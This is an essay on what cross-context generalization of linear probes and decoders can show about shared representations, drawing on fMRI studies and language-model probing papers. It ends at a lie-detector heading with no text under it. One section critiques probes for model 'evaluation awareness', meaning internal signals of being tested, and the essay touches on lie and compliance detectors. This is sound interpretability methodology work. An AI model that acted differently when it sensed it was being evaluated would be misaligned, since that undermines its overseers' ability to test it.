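# What cross-context decoder generalization can prove about shared representations in language models

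## What a transfer test measures and what "shared representation" can mean

A decoder is a classifier that predicts some variable, such as the object a person is looking at or the sentiment of a sentence, from the activity of a brain or an artificial neural network. Cross-context generalization occurs when a decoder trained on activity from one condition also works on activity from another. Cognitive neuroscientists have tested for this since at least 2005, often to argue that a brain region has one common code for, say, seen and imagined objects. Researchers who study the internals of language models now run the same test and often draw the same conclusion. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what "common code" means and on some simple geometry.

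### The test

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers called activations, with one list for each word or word fragment at each layer of the network. A list of 4,096 activations is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Suppose a researcher runs a few thousand restaurant reviews through a model, half of them favourable, and records the activations at the end of each review. If favourable reviews tend to land in a different part of the space from unfavourable ones, a simple classifier, called a probe, can tell them apart. A probe is usually linear, which means it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results into a score, and outputs "favourable" when the score passes a threshold. The probes in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, recover the subject, verb and object of a sentence with high accuracy.

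The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. The simplest choice is the direction from the mean activation of the unfavourable reviews to the mean of the favourable ones, which is the coding direction for whether a review is favourable.

The researcher next runs the restaurant probe, unchanged, on film reviews. The context is whatever differs between training and testing, here the kind of thing under review, and cross-context transfer is how well the probe does in the new context. That score means little without the within-context ceiling, which is the performance of a probe trained and tested in the same context. If a probe trained on film reviews gets only 80% of other film reviews right, a score of 78% from the restaurant probe is close to the ceiling. Careful studies now test every pairing of contexts. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which looks for signals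 that a question is underspecified, tests a probe from every domain in every other domain, reports the results in a grid with the ceilings on the diagonal, and also measures the angles between the coding directions.

### Where the inference comes from

In neuroscience, the activity often comes from fMRI, which measures blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The pattern across voxels corresponds to the activations in a language model. In *Multivariate cross-classification*, Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015) proposed that name for the transfer test and reviewed about a decade of results. In their example, a person sees or touches apples and bananas. A classifier learns to identify the fruit from the patterns evoked by sight, then has to label the patterns evoked by touch. Success, they wrote, "would provide direct evidence that the neural representations are similar across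 the two contexts".

Inferring a shared representation from decoder transfer takes two steps, which a 2017 methods paper, *Resolving the neural dynamics of visual and auditory scene processing*, distinguishes. Correct cross-classification indicates similar sensor patterns, and researchers then interpret the similarity as tolerance of the neural representation to whatever differs between the conditions. The first step is close to a description of the measurement, but the second is disputed, and research on language models makes much the same inference. When probes for grammaticality transferred between languages, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) took this to suggest that models can develop a language-general encoding of grammaticality.

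Kaplan and his co-authors warned that a classifier could transfer without a common code for the objects. If one of the two objects attracts more attention, both by sight and by touch, the classifier could transfer by detecting attention alone. (Similarly, if unhappy customers write longer reviews of both restaurants and films, a classifier that detects only length will transfer well.) They also advised reporting both training directions, so that people don't pick the better one, and treating within-context accuracy as a "soft ceiling".

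Their survey also describes a failed transfer that a later study did not reproduce. In 2008 Ilan Dinstein and colleagues scanned people as they made or watched the hand shapes of rock, paper, scissors. In one region, the anterior intraparietal sulcus, a classifier could tell the shapes apart when it was trained and tested on the same condition, performing or watching, but not when it was trained on one and tested on the other. Two years later Nikolaas Oosterhof and colleagues grouped voxels differently, along the folded surface of the cortex, and got above-chance transfer in the same region. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the better voxel selection may explain the difference. This is not certain, because the experiments differed in other ways too, but the 2008 null result clearly does not show that the region uses separate codes for performing and watching.

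In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017; a different Kaplan) criticise a broader claim, which they call the "decoder's dictum". It holds that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Defenders of the dictum usually argue that a single downstream neuron could compute a weighted sum, so anything a linear classifier finds is in a format the brain could use. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein think the dictum is false because even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does. In one study, the direction of visual motion was decoded with 86% accuracy from primary visual cortex and 65% from area V5/MT+. Yet most cells in MT+ encode motion direction, while fewer than half the neurons in primary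 visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. A researcher relying on decoding accuracy would wrongly identify primary visual cortex as the motion area.

Poor decoding can make a representation seem absent when it is present. In macaques, single-neuron recordings show that the anterior face patches strongly represent face identity, but fMRI decoding could not recover it from the same patches.

The same worry applies to artificial networks, where it can be stated mathematically. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth variable from a network with enough random, untrained features. In their simulation, an untrained network about 100 units wide matched a trained one on probe accuracy. The variables accounted for nearly all the variation in the activations of a network trained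 with a penalty on large weights, but most of the variation in the random network was unrelated to them. The probe had still found a combination of the random network's activations that predicted the variables.

The best argument for transfer is that it is a harder test than plain decoding. There is no particular reason to expect an accidental pattern in restaurant reviews to recur in film reviews. But the two contexts can share accidental patterns, and Kutluozen and colleagues count transfer only as a necessary condition for the kind of representation they define. Failing the test, after suitable calibration, is evidence against such a representation, but passing does not establish one. In the simulation, even the random network caught up on out-of-distribution tests once it was wide enough. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* (Soto and Narasiwodeyar, 2023) showed that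 the test produces false positives for invariance in brain data.

### Three claims under one word

When someone writes that two contexts "share" a representation, they may mean any of three things.

The weakest meaning is *shared readout*, which is that one probe works in both contexts. The transfer test measures this, so a success establishes it directly, up to sampling error. Shared readout is enough for a company that only wants to flag unhappy customers.

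*Shared geometry* means that the coding directions are parallel. For example, the direction from an unfavourable to a favourable review is the same for restaurants as for films. Researchers measure this with the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they are parallel, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

*Shared use* means that the same later computation operates on the same variable in both contexts. For example, the computation that turns "favourable" into a prediction that the diner will come back is also used when the model predicts that the viewer will recommend the film. This is usually what people care about when they say that a model "has a concept" of something. Each of the three claims is more ambitious than the last, but it doesn't always imply the earlier ones. Shared use could occur without parallel directions if a later layer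 read only the part of the code common to both contexts.

Decoding a property from a model does not show that the model uses it. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021), which applies lessons from neuroscience to machine learning, cites an experiment in which probes could decode a property that the experimenters had injected into the inputs at random. The probes' success was therefore no sign that the property mattered to the task. Ritchie and colleagues discuss a similar result in the brain. In a shape-discrimination experiment, fMRI patterns in two visual regions carried the category of the shape, but decoding differed between correct and incorrect trials in only one of them, the lateral occipital complex. The information in the other region could be decoded but apparently wasn't used for the task.

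*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a case in which the information probes could read from a language model did not show how the model used it. The two contexts are the same model before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training left the representation essentially unchanged at the positions of the text being judged, wherever the test was informative. The probes did worse across versions at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, and the deficit grew with depth. For judgements of authorship, it averaged 0.7 to 1.9 units of d′ in the upper third of the network. d′ is the distance between the mean scores of the two classes, in standard deviations, so a loss of 1.9 is very large. A researcher who ran the transfer test only on the text positions would have found an excellent match between two models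 that handle the information differently by the time they answer.

Determining whether the network uses a shared representation across contexts requires changing the variable inside the network and observing the output. We can examine the gap between readout and geometry with arithmetic alone.

### A worked example

In each context, let the two class means lie a distance |d| on either side of that context's centre. Activations scatter around their class mean with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in every direction, so the signal-to-noise ratio is |d|/s. The probe lies along context A's coding direction, with its threshold halfway between A's two class means. For now, the two contexts have the same centre, and the angle between their coding directions is θ.

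A linear probe registers only an activation's position along its own line. Along that line, B's class means lie |d| cos θ on either side of the threshold, and the noise is still s. The probe makes an error when the noise carries an activation across the threshold. So

accuracy in B = Φ(|d| cos θ / s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The within-context ceiling is the same expression with cos θ = 1. The table gives a few cases. Its last column is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; chance is 0.5.

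| Signal-to-noise ratio | Cosine | Offset | Ceiling in B | Transfer accuracy | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | none | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.5 | none | 99.9% | 93.3% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.2 | none | 99.9% | 72.6% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1 | 4s | 99.9% | 57.9% | 1.00 |

In the second row transfer is 93%, even though the coding directions are 60 degrees apart. The share of B's squared class separation that lies on the common axis is cos² θ, which is a quarter. The other three quarters lie in directions the probe does not use. If the researcher deleted the common axis from the activations and trained a fresh probe in B on what was left, the remaining separation would be |d| sin θ, about 2.6s, and the fresh probe would be right 99.5% of the time. The part of the code specific to B therefore classifies B more accurately on its own than the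 part shared with A does.

Transfer accuracy can rank pairs in the wrong order. The pair in the fourth row has identical coding directions but a weak signal, and it transfers at 84%, while the pair that is 60 degrees apart transfers at 93%. Comparing transfer accuracy with the ceiling corrects this. In this simple model, you can convert both accuracies back into normal scores and divide the transfer score by the ceiling score to get the cosine. For the pair 60 degrees apart, 93.3% corresponds to a score of 1.5 and the ceiling to 3, so the cosine is 0.5. This method is least reliable when the ceiling is close to 100%. With 500 test examples, a ceiling of 99.9% means about one error, which is too few to distinguish a normal score of 3 from one of 3.5.

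Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived a slightly more general form of the same formula, with the noise measured along the probe's direction. In a small network trained on synthetic data, the measured transfer error matched the formula well. They also point out that a negative cosine gives transfer below chance, because the probe then has the classes reversed.

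Their data from a real language model, Gemma 4 E2B, show that accuracy can be high even when alignment is low. The probe had to identify which of two languages a word came from, and the contexts were word pairs such as *water* and *agua*, 80 for each of 18 language pairs. The average cosine between the difference vectors of two word pairs was only 0.207, yet probes trained on 40 pairs classified the words of the other 40 with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Pooling explains part of this. If the difference vectors all have the same length and the same cosine of 0.207 with one another, the average of forty of them has a cosine of about 0.43 with a new one, because the differences between individual pairs partly cancel. So a probe trained on many contexts can transfer well to a new context even though no two contexts align closely. When the researchers made the last block's feed-forward layer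 more linear, the average cosine rose to 0.242 and accuracy rose to 95.3%, a small gain in the direction the formula predicts.

A probe can also transfer poorly when the coding directions are identical. In the last row of the table, the only difference is that all of B's activations have moved by 4s along the probe, perhaps because film reviews use warmer language in general. The unfavourable class, which used to lie 3s below the threshold, now lies 1s above it, so the probe gets only 16% of it right. It gets practically all of the favourable class right, which brings the average to 58%, not far above chance. So neither success nor failure in a transfer test shows whether the codes are the same.

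AUROC is unaffected by the offset, because moving every score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an example across 20 domains in which the probes' directions transferred but their thresholds did not. The average AUROC was 0.952 within domains and 0.943 across them. Accuracy at a fixed threshold averaged 0.880 across domains but fell to 0.556 in the worst cases.

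But a high AUROC doesn't show that the angle is small, since AUROC is still 0.98 at 60 degrees. The compliance result is more informative because its ceiling is modest. A ceiling of 0.999 would have left open whether the directions are close to parallel. Under the simple model the AUROC is Φ(√2 |d| cos θ / s), so the same division of normal scores gives a cosine of roughly 0.95 for those two averages. This suggests that the directions are close to parallel, though the estimate is crude because it treats 380 pairs of domains as one.

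A difference in scale between contexts can lower a score, just as an offset can. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes to read the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes from a vision model's activations, then tested them on the same layouts in a different drawing style. They first centred the activations within each style to remove any offset. The correlation between predicted and true positions averaged 0.65 across styles, compared with 0.91 within a style. But R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean, fell as low as −58.8 because the activations had a different scale in the second style. An untrained network of the same design had a cross-style correlation of 0.23, so some of the transfer does not come from learning, presumably because a figure on the left in one style is also on the left in the other.

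The model's least realistic assumption is that noise is equal in every direction. In the activations that *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) examined, nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. A cosine weighted by the data's covariance explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

This also changes what counts as a small cosine. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value in 8,192 dimensions, but about 0.1 in 100 dimensions. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.10 to 0.13 between the coding directions for hallucination in different datasets. That is a weak but real alignment if the baseline is 0.01, and about what unrelated directions would give if it is 0.1. In the same paper, the cosine had a correlation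 of 0.86 with transfer AUROC, which favours real alignment, though over only six pairs. Estimation error also makes a small cosine harder to interpret, because two noisy estimates of the same direction will not be parallel. *Knowing When Not to Answer* accounts for this by splitting each dataset in half and measuring the angle between the two halves' directions.

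## Position and orientation in human visual cortex: a known false positive

Researchers can check whether a transfer test misleads by running it on a brain area where they already know how the variables are encoded, such as primary visual cortex (V1). Most V1 neurons respond to edges of a particular orientation in a small part of the visual field. A neuron that responds to a vertical edge at the top right of a screen mostly stays quiet when the edge turns horizontal, and a different neuron responds instead. So V1 has no single set of neurons that signals "top right" at every orientation. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, by Soto and Narasiwodeyar, reports that a decoder trained to read position at one orientation still transferred almost perfectly to others.

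### The experiment

Five volunteers each spent about eight hours in an fMRI scanner. They saw gratings (patches of parallel stripes) in one of four positions around the centre of a screen and at one of four orientations (0°, 45°, 90° and 135°). Their task was to report which side of a small central ring had a gap, which kept their eyes still and their attention off the gratings. The design called for 3,240 trials per person, enough for the researchers to treat each participant as a separate experiment.

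The researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish gratings at the top right from gratings at the bottom left, using a single orientation, and then tested it on separate scanning runs at all four orientations. They ran one analysis for each combination of five participants and four training orientations, and in all 20 the classifier performed above chance at every orientation (p < .001). Under the usual interpretation of cross-classification, this means that V1 represents position independently of orientation.

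The classifier could transfer because a voxel is much larger than a neuron. V1 contains a smooth map of the visual field, coarse enough for voxels 2.4 mm wide to pick up. Orientation varies much more finely, with neurons for different orientations less than a millimetre apart. A voxel covering the top right of the visual field therefore contains neurons for both vertical and horizontal stripes. When the stripes turn, one group becomes less active and the other more active, but the voxel's total activity, which is all the classifier receives, stays about the same.

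Whether this counts as a false positive depends on the claim. Voxels do support a shared readout, since one classifier works at every orientation. Even at the level of neurons, a cell elsewhere in the brain could recover position by adding up the responses of all the "top right" neurons, whatever their preferred orientation. The false conclusion is that the same neurons encode position in the same way at each orientation. Soto and Narasiwodeyar acknowledge that a minority of V1 neurons are not tuned to orientation, so the code is not completely context-specific.

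Another set of analyses reversed the roles, decoding orientation across changes in position. The classifier trained at either the top right or the bottom left and chose among four orientations, so chance was 25%. It beat chance at the training position in eight of the ten analyses, and two of those eight showed significant transfer to a new position. A test with a 5% false positive rate would give an average of 0.4 significant results in eight analyses, but with so few analyses the excess just missed significance. The evidence for false positives in this experiment therefore comes mostly from the analyses that decoded position.

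### Testing against both extremes

A code can lie anywhere between context-specific and context-invariant. Soto and Narasiwodeyar call codes nearer to invariance "tolerant" and codes nearer to specificity "sensitive". Most researchers want to know which kind a code is, but the available tests can only reject one of the two extremes.

Cross-classification tests the null hypothesis that nothing transfers between contexts. Above-chance accuracy in the new context is therefore evidence against a completely context-specific code, but it does not rule out a code that is highly sensitive to context.

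The *classification accuracy invariance* test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the classifier is equally accurate in all contexts. If accuracy drops reliably between the training context and a new one, the code is not invariant.

The *decoding separability* test has invariance as its null hypothesis too, but uses more of the data. It works with decision values, which are the classifier's scores measured from the threshold. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each value falls. The decoding separability test instead compares the whole distribution of decision values for the same stimulus in two contexts. If those distributions are p₁(z) and p₂(z), the distance between them is

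L1 = ∫ |p₁(z) − p₂(z)| dz

which is 0 when the distributions coincide and 2 when they do not overlap at all. The researchers add up this distance over the classes. They then shuffle the context labels 5,000 times to see how large a distance chance alone would produce.

Suppose the two classes lie 3 standard deviations on either side of the threshold in one context and 4 in the other. The classifier is right 99.87% of the time in the first context and 99.997% in the second, a difference that would almost never show up in 135 trials per stimulus. But each class's distributions in the two contexts are separated by an L1 distance of 0.77, which is easy to detect.

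The results were similar for position in V1. Accuracy did not drop significantly in any participant, so the accuracy invariance test detected no failure of invariance, but the decoding separability test found differences in all five participants and in 17 of the 20 analyses. For orientation, where accuracy was far from perfect, the accuracy test did better, finding a drop in all eight analyses with a usable classifier. The decoding separability test found differences in eight of all ten orientation analyses.

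The researchers propose running a test against each extreme and reading the two results together:

| | No significant transfer | Significant transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **No significant evidence against invariance** | Inconclusive | Tolerant or invariant code likely |
| **Significant evidence against invariance** | Sensitive or specific code likely | Inconclusive |

Under this scheme, the position result changes from "invariant" to "inconclusive" in the analyses where the decision values differed, which is an improvement but still doesn't identify the code correctly. In the other three analyses, neither test against invariance was significant, so the scheme still gives the wrong answer. A non-significant result is also a weak basis for a positive conclusion, because small or noisy experiments are more likely to produce one. The argument for the top right cell is that both tests use the same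 data, so if noise didn't prevent researchers from rejecting specificity, it probably didn't prevent them from rejecting invariance either. This requires the two tests to be about equally sensitive, and in some of the simulations below they are not.

Researchers still often draw conclusions about codes from transfer alone. The tutorial for *NeuroDecodeR*, a software package for neural decoding, trains a classifier to identify 25 people from left-profile photographs and tests it on right profiles. It treats high accuracy as evidence that the representation of identity is invariant to head orientation. *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals* (2026) used transfer between real and apparent motion to test for a shared code for direction. Accuracy stayed at chance whichever type of motion the classifier was trained on, even when its regularisation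 setting was varied over eight orders of magnitude. According to the table, such a failure suggests separate codes only if there is also significant evidence against invariance, such as a reliable drop from the within-context ceiling.

### A measurement can hide a difference but cannot create one

Soto, Vucovich and Ashby proved in *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations* (2018) that the two kinds of test are not equally trustworthy. In their terms, a variable has *encoding separability* when the full distribution of neural responses to each of its values is the same in every context, and *decoding separability* when the distribution of decoded values is the same in every context.

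Let r be the list of neural responses and g the procedure that turns it into a decoded value. If r has the same distribution in both contexts and we apply the same g in each, then g(r) also has the same distribution in both. A real difference in decoded values must therefore come from a real difference in the neural responses.

A linear decoder reduces many numbers to one, so different responses can give the same output. If the average responses to a stimulus differ between contexts by a vector δ, and the decoder has weights b, the decoded averages differ by b·δ, the sum of the products of their entries. That sum is zero whenever δ is at right angles to b. The vectors at right angles to b form a line when there are two neurons and a 99-dimensional space when there are 100, so a large difference in responses can easily leave the decoded average unchanged.

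fMRI adds another many-to-one map, from neurons to voxels, before the decoder does anything. The argument covers both steps together. It also puts the three tests in order, because each discards more information than the one before:

- If the decision values have the same distribution in both contexts, accuracy must be the same.
- If accuracy is the same in both contexts and above chance in one, it must be above chance in the other.

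Neither statement holds in reverse, so above-chance transfer is the furthest removed from the neural code. Soto and colleagues conclude that such transfer provides no information about encoding separability, and that researchers had been interpreting the test backwards. They consider a failure to transfer the informative result.

Transfer cannot prove invariance, but the claim that it provides "no information" is a bit strong. Given a good signal, an invariant code always transfers, while a context-specific code sometimes does not, so a success should raise our confidence in invariance at least a little. How much depends on how often context-specific codes transfer. If they transfer 30% of the time, a success favours invariance over specificity by a factor of about three. If they nearly always transfer, a success is almost no evidence for invariance.

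The asymmetry also depends on the measurement working the same way in both contexts. In fMRI, researchers estimate neural activity from a delayed, smeared-out blood-oxygen response. If that response differs between contexts, for instance because one kind of stimulus lasts longer, identical neural codes can produce different estimates. Soto and Narasiwodeyar advise designing experiments so that such factors do not vary with context.

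### How easily separate codes pass

Nobody can set the true degree of context-sensitivity in V1, so Soto and Narasiwodeyar also simulated codes that were completely context-specific. Ten "channels", each of which stood for a group of similar neurons, responded to orientation. Each of 100 simulated voxels had an activity equal to a weighted sum of the channel responses plus noise.

In the first simulation, the channels had evenly spaced preferences in one context and random preferences, widths and heights in the other. The researchers then chose the voxel weights for the second context so that its voxel patterns resembled those of the first. The false positive rate of cross-classification was well above the nominal 5% at every noise level where the classifier worked. Adding the accuracy invariance test helped when noise was low. But at intermediate noise, where accuracy was a realistic 40–60%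 on a four-way choice, the two tests together often wrongly indicated a tolerant code, because noise weakened the accuracy invariance test faster than it weakened cross-classification. This error never occurred when decoding separability was the second test instead.

This shows that a false positive is possible, but the researchers built the measurement to produce one. To estimate how common the problem is, they counted the ways of choosing voxel weights that would make two different codes look identical. Each stimulus imposes one equation on a voxel's weights, and there are two sets of weights to choose, one for each context. With S stimuli and C channels, and as long as S is no larger than 2C, the share of dimensions left free comes to

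1 − S / 2C

With four stimuli and ten channels, the formula gives 0.8. Weights drawn at random would still almost never satisfy the equations exactly, so Soto and Narasiwodeyar are wrong to conclude from this value that the large majority of possible measurements would produce false invariance. A flat sheet, for comparison, has two of the three dimensions of the room it is in, but a random point in the room has no chance of landing precisely on the sheet. The formula does support their advice to use many values of the target variable, since every extra value removes some of the freedom to match two different codes by accident.

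The second simulation is better evidence because nobody tuned it to produce a false positive. Two separate populations of neurons encoded orientation, one active only in the first context and the other only in the second. They had the same range of preferred orientations, and each voxel contained a similar mixture of both. The researchers then made the mixtures increasingly different by adding random noise to the weights, from half the average weight up to five times as much.

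Cross-classification gave a false positive almost every time when the differences were small, and in about 30% of runs when they were largest. The accuracy invariance test had almost no power to detect small differences and about 60% power to detect large ones. The decoding separability test detected nearly every difference, which changed most of the false positives to "inconclusive". By the likelihood argument above, transfer provides almost no evidence against separate populations when the differences between them are small.

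The decoding separability test has done less well on real data. Soto and colleagues applied it to brain scans of people viewing two men's faces with neutral or sad expressions. An earlier behavioural study with the same images had found that expression affected how people perceived identity, so the theory predicted a difference somewhere in the brain. The researchers found none in their planned whole-brain analysis. In a later exploratory comparison, they found stronger violations for identity than for expression in the left temporal lobe, but they say this result needs confirmation.

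### What carries over to language models

These studies measured brains, so applying them to language models is an extrapolation. Part of the problem disappears in language models because a researcher can record every activation at a given layer, whereas a voxel can mix signals from separate populations of neurons. If restaurant reviews and film reviews used entirely different units to encode "favourable", a probe that relied only on the restaurant units would perform at chance on film reviews.

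According to *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, when a decoder transfers between recordings of individual neurons, the brain plausibly implements a similar readout. The case is arguably stronger in a language model, because the next layer receives the same activations as the probe, whereas no neuron receives the activity of a voxel. Transfer then shows that the network could use the same readout in both contexts, whether or not it does.

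But the decoder is still a many-to-one map, and a probe on 4,096 activations ignores 4,095 independent directions. Soto and colleagues advise caution about invariance even when researchers decode from direct recordings, as they do with language models.

Researchers often add further many-to-one steps, such as averaging activations over the words of a text. Suppose a film review carries its whole "favourable" signal on the last of ten words, with a strength of 10, and a restaurant review carries a signal of strength 1 on every word. Both average 1, so a probe trained on averages would transfer perfectly between two quite different ways of storing the information, much as the V1 classifier did. Dimension reduction can have the same effect. If a researcher keeps only the 50 directions with the most variation, any context-specific part of the code outside them disappears before the probe is trained.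 Researchers can easily check for both problems in a language model by repeating the test word by word and with all the dimensions.

The rule that measurement cannot create a difference also assumes that both contexts are processed identically. Subtracting each context's own mean, a common way to remove an offset, can violate this assumption. Suppose that favourable and unfavourable reviews have the same activations in both contexts, at a distance |d| on either side of a common centre, but that half of the restaurant reviews and 80% of the film reviews are favourable. The mean of the film reviews lies 0.6|d| towards the favourable side, so subtracting it shifts every film review 0.6|d| towards the unfavourable side and creates a difference that was not in the network. Balancing the classes, or subtracting the midpoint between the two class means, avoids this.

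A bigger difficulty is that complete invariance is usually false. The activations at the end of a film review also contain information about films, so their distribution will differ from that of restaurant-review activations even if the network encodes "favourable" identically in both. Some of that information may add an offset to the probe's score. The decoding separability test would then correctly reject invariance, but the result would provide no information about the coding directions.

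*Pattern difference invariance*, another test that Soto and colleagues discuss, provides a better null hypothesis for this purpose. It compares the difference between the class means in one context with the same difference in the other, so an offset common to both classes cancels out. In fMRI this test has the usual weakness that the map from neurons to voxels can erase a discrepancy. With the full set of activations there is no such map, so the class differences match only if they are the same at that layer. This amounts to shared geometry plus coding directions of equal length. The test compares only averages, so it would miss a change in the spread of the activations.

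Even with a sensible null hypothesis, the four-cell table becomes less useful as the dataset grows. The V1 experiment had about 135 trials per stimulus and could reliably detect an 8-point drop in accuracy. A study of a language model can easily have 5,000 test examples per context. A probe might have 95% accuracy in its own context, 94% in a second and 52% in a third. With 5,000 examples per context, both 94% and 52% are significantly above chance and significantly below 95%, so both new contexts land in the "inconclusive" cell, although the probe transfers almost completely to one and hardly at all to the other. Few pairs of contexts will be identical or completely unrelated, so with enough data researchers will usually reject both null hypotheses.

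The useful question is then how large the difference is. Soto and Narasiwodeyar tried to measure this in fMRI with an "invariance coefficient", which runs from 0 for non-overlapping representations to 1 for identical ones. In a simulation where they knew the true values, estimates from the stimulus classifier's decision values were practically uncorrelated with them (−0.04). Estimates from a classifier trained to identify the context had a correlation of 0.38, but captured only 14% of the variation and tended to overstate invariance. They concluded that researchers probably cannot measure the degree of invariance precisely from indirect recordings.

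Language models make this easier, but not trivial. The simulation used only five channels so that the researchers could compute the true overlap, and nobody can estimate a full probability distribution over 4,096 activations from a few thousand examples. Researchers can instead estimate particular differences, with confidence intervals: the angle between the coding directions, the ratio of their lengths, the offset along the probe in units of the noise, and how well a new probe does once the shared direction is removed. Splitting one context in half, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* does for angles, shows how large each of these would be from sampling error alone.

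Researchers also need something to compare an estimate with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which standard analyses found brain regions "predictive of social emotions" in a dead fish. It argues that probing and other interpretability methods can produce equally plausible findings in networks with random weights, and that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses. One alternative explanation for a transfer result is that the two contexts have separate codes and the probe detects something else they share. Researchers can estimate how much transfer this would produce, for instance by training a probe on the suspected cue alone, and see how much of the observed transfer remains unexplained.

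## Probes that may transfer because the prompts share their wording

A confound is something that varies with the variable a researcher wants to decode, as length did in the example of unhappy customers who write longer reviews. Language model studies are especially prone to confounds that recur in both the training and test contexts, because researchers often create the labels by writing two kinds of prompt. Every prompt labelled "lie" may then contain the same sentence in both contexts.

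### Confounds in brain decoding

Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, showed that common decoding methods are vulnerable to confounds that older fMRI analyses remove. Neuroskeptic's magazine column about the paper, in *fMRI*, gives the example of people imagining apples or bananas, who differ in which fruit they find harder to imagine. These differences cancel in a group average. But researchers usually train a separate decoder for each person, and the decoder can use activity in a brain region that responds to mental effort to distinguish the fruits, whichever one that person finds harder. Woolgar, Golland and Bode trace the problem to "directionless summary statistics". A decoder can reach the same 80% accuracy whether apples or bananas produced more activity, so averaging accuracies across people cannot cancel the effect.

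Todd and colleagues analyzed a real dataset with two tasks that were equally difficult on average. They could decode the task from several brain areas, but not after controlling for each person's reaction times, a rough measure of difficulty. Like Ritchie and colleagues later, they objected only to inferring representation from decoding.

Testing the decoder on new people can expose a confound that varies between people, but not one that points the same way in everyone. For example, a decoder that relies on apples being harder will fail on someone who struggles with bananas. Ramírez, Revsine and Merriam (2020), in *What do across-subject analyses really tell us about neural coding?*, simulated 20 people as randomly wired networks, so that the same unit did different things in different networks. In every network, however, the same conditions produced a stronger overall signal, and each unit's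 sensitivity was the same from one network to the next. (Real voxels also differ in sensitivity, probably in similar places across people once researchers have aligned their brains anatomically.) A classifier trained on some of the networks identified the conditions in a left-out network more often than chance, even though the networks had no detailed code in common.

The same confound can also make data appear to contain a specific code that isn't there. In another simulation, the conditions stood for faces seen from five angles, and the two profile views had the strongest signals. The researchers took the routine step of subtracting the average pattern across conditions. The left and right profiles then differed from the average in the same direction, so they looked alike. The analysis always favoured a mirror-symmetric code, although the simulation contained a different one. Ramírez and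 colleagues also examined the images from a published study that had used this method to test for mirror symmetry, and found imbalances in brightness and contrast of roughly the predicted kind.

### A probe for "functional metacognition"

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, looked for internal variables that track a model's situation, such as whether someone is evaluating it, how capable it is and how much is at stake. They studied six variables and wrote a pair of framings for each. For evaluation awareness, the framings were "Your answer will be scored for correctness" and "A friend is asking you this casually". Both framings in a pair came before the same question, and each variable had 200 pairs of prompts. The questions were school maths problems for four variables and multiple-choice exam questions for the other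 two.

The researchers then tested the probes on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Average accuracy was 94% in Qwen3-14B, 80% in the 30-billion-parameter version, 75% in the largest Qwen model, 68% in the smallest and 54% in Llama-4-Scout. They concluded that the probes in the Qwen models had detected a "task-general internal variable", because a probe that detected maths formatting could not separate formal from casual framings of trivia questions.

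Because the probe transfers to SimpleQA, it can't be detecting only maths formatting. But the SimpleQA questions used the same framing templates as the training questions, and Li and colleagues report no test with reworded templates. A probe that detects the phrase "scored for correctness" would therefore transfer just as a probe for evaluation awareness would.

Their results by layer make the simpler explanation more plausible. In the 30-billion-parameter model, a probe on the first of 48 layers already identified the evaluation framing with 99% accuracy and the effort framing ("Answer immediately" or "Take your time") with 100%. The model has done very little computation by that layer, but recognising words doesn't need much. Li and colleagues suggest that early layers encode surface features of the task and that deeper layers encode the general variables. Testing the probes on held-out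 wording would check this. If the suggestion is right, the early probes should fail and the deep ones should still work.

They also found that a single direction accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance in the activation differences between the two framings, across the six variables. They attribute this direction to a signal that the prompt "has been modified". That explanation can't be right as it stands, because both framings in each pair are modifications, so something else must differ between them, perhaps length or formality. An easy check would be to run each probe on the prompts for the other five variables. If the probe for risk also separates "scored for correctness" from "a friend is asking", it is not specific to risk.

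The SimpleQA scores are unreliable because they seem to come from few test prompts, 32 per variable for Qwen3-14B and only four for the largest model. The risk probe's drop from 100% to 50% in the 30-billion-parameter model may also be an artefact. An offset that moved every SimpleQA prompt to the same side of the threshold would cause the same drop. AUROC would show whether the probe's direction still separates the two classes.

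The best evidence that these directions matter comes from steering, or adding a direction to the activations while the model writes its answer. The 30-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 491 words when it was steered towards low effort and 680 when it was steered towards high effort. So the direction affects the output, but a direction that encodes the instruction "Give only the final answer" should also shorten answers. The headline gain in accuracy, from 25% to 44%, compares steering Qwen3-14B towards low capability with steering it towards high capability. That is a change from 4 to 7 correct answers out of 16, and the model got 6 without steering.

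### A lie detector with perfect transfer

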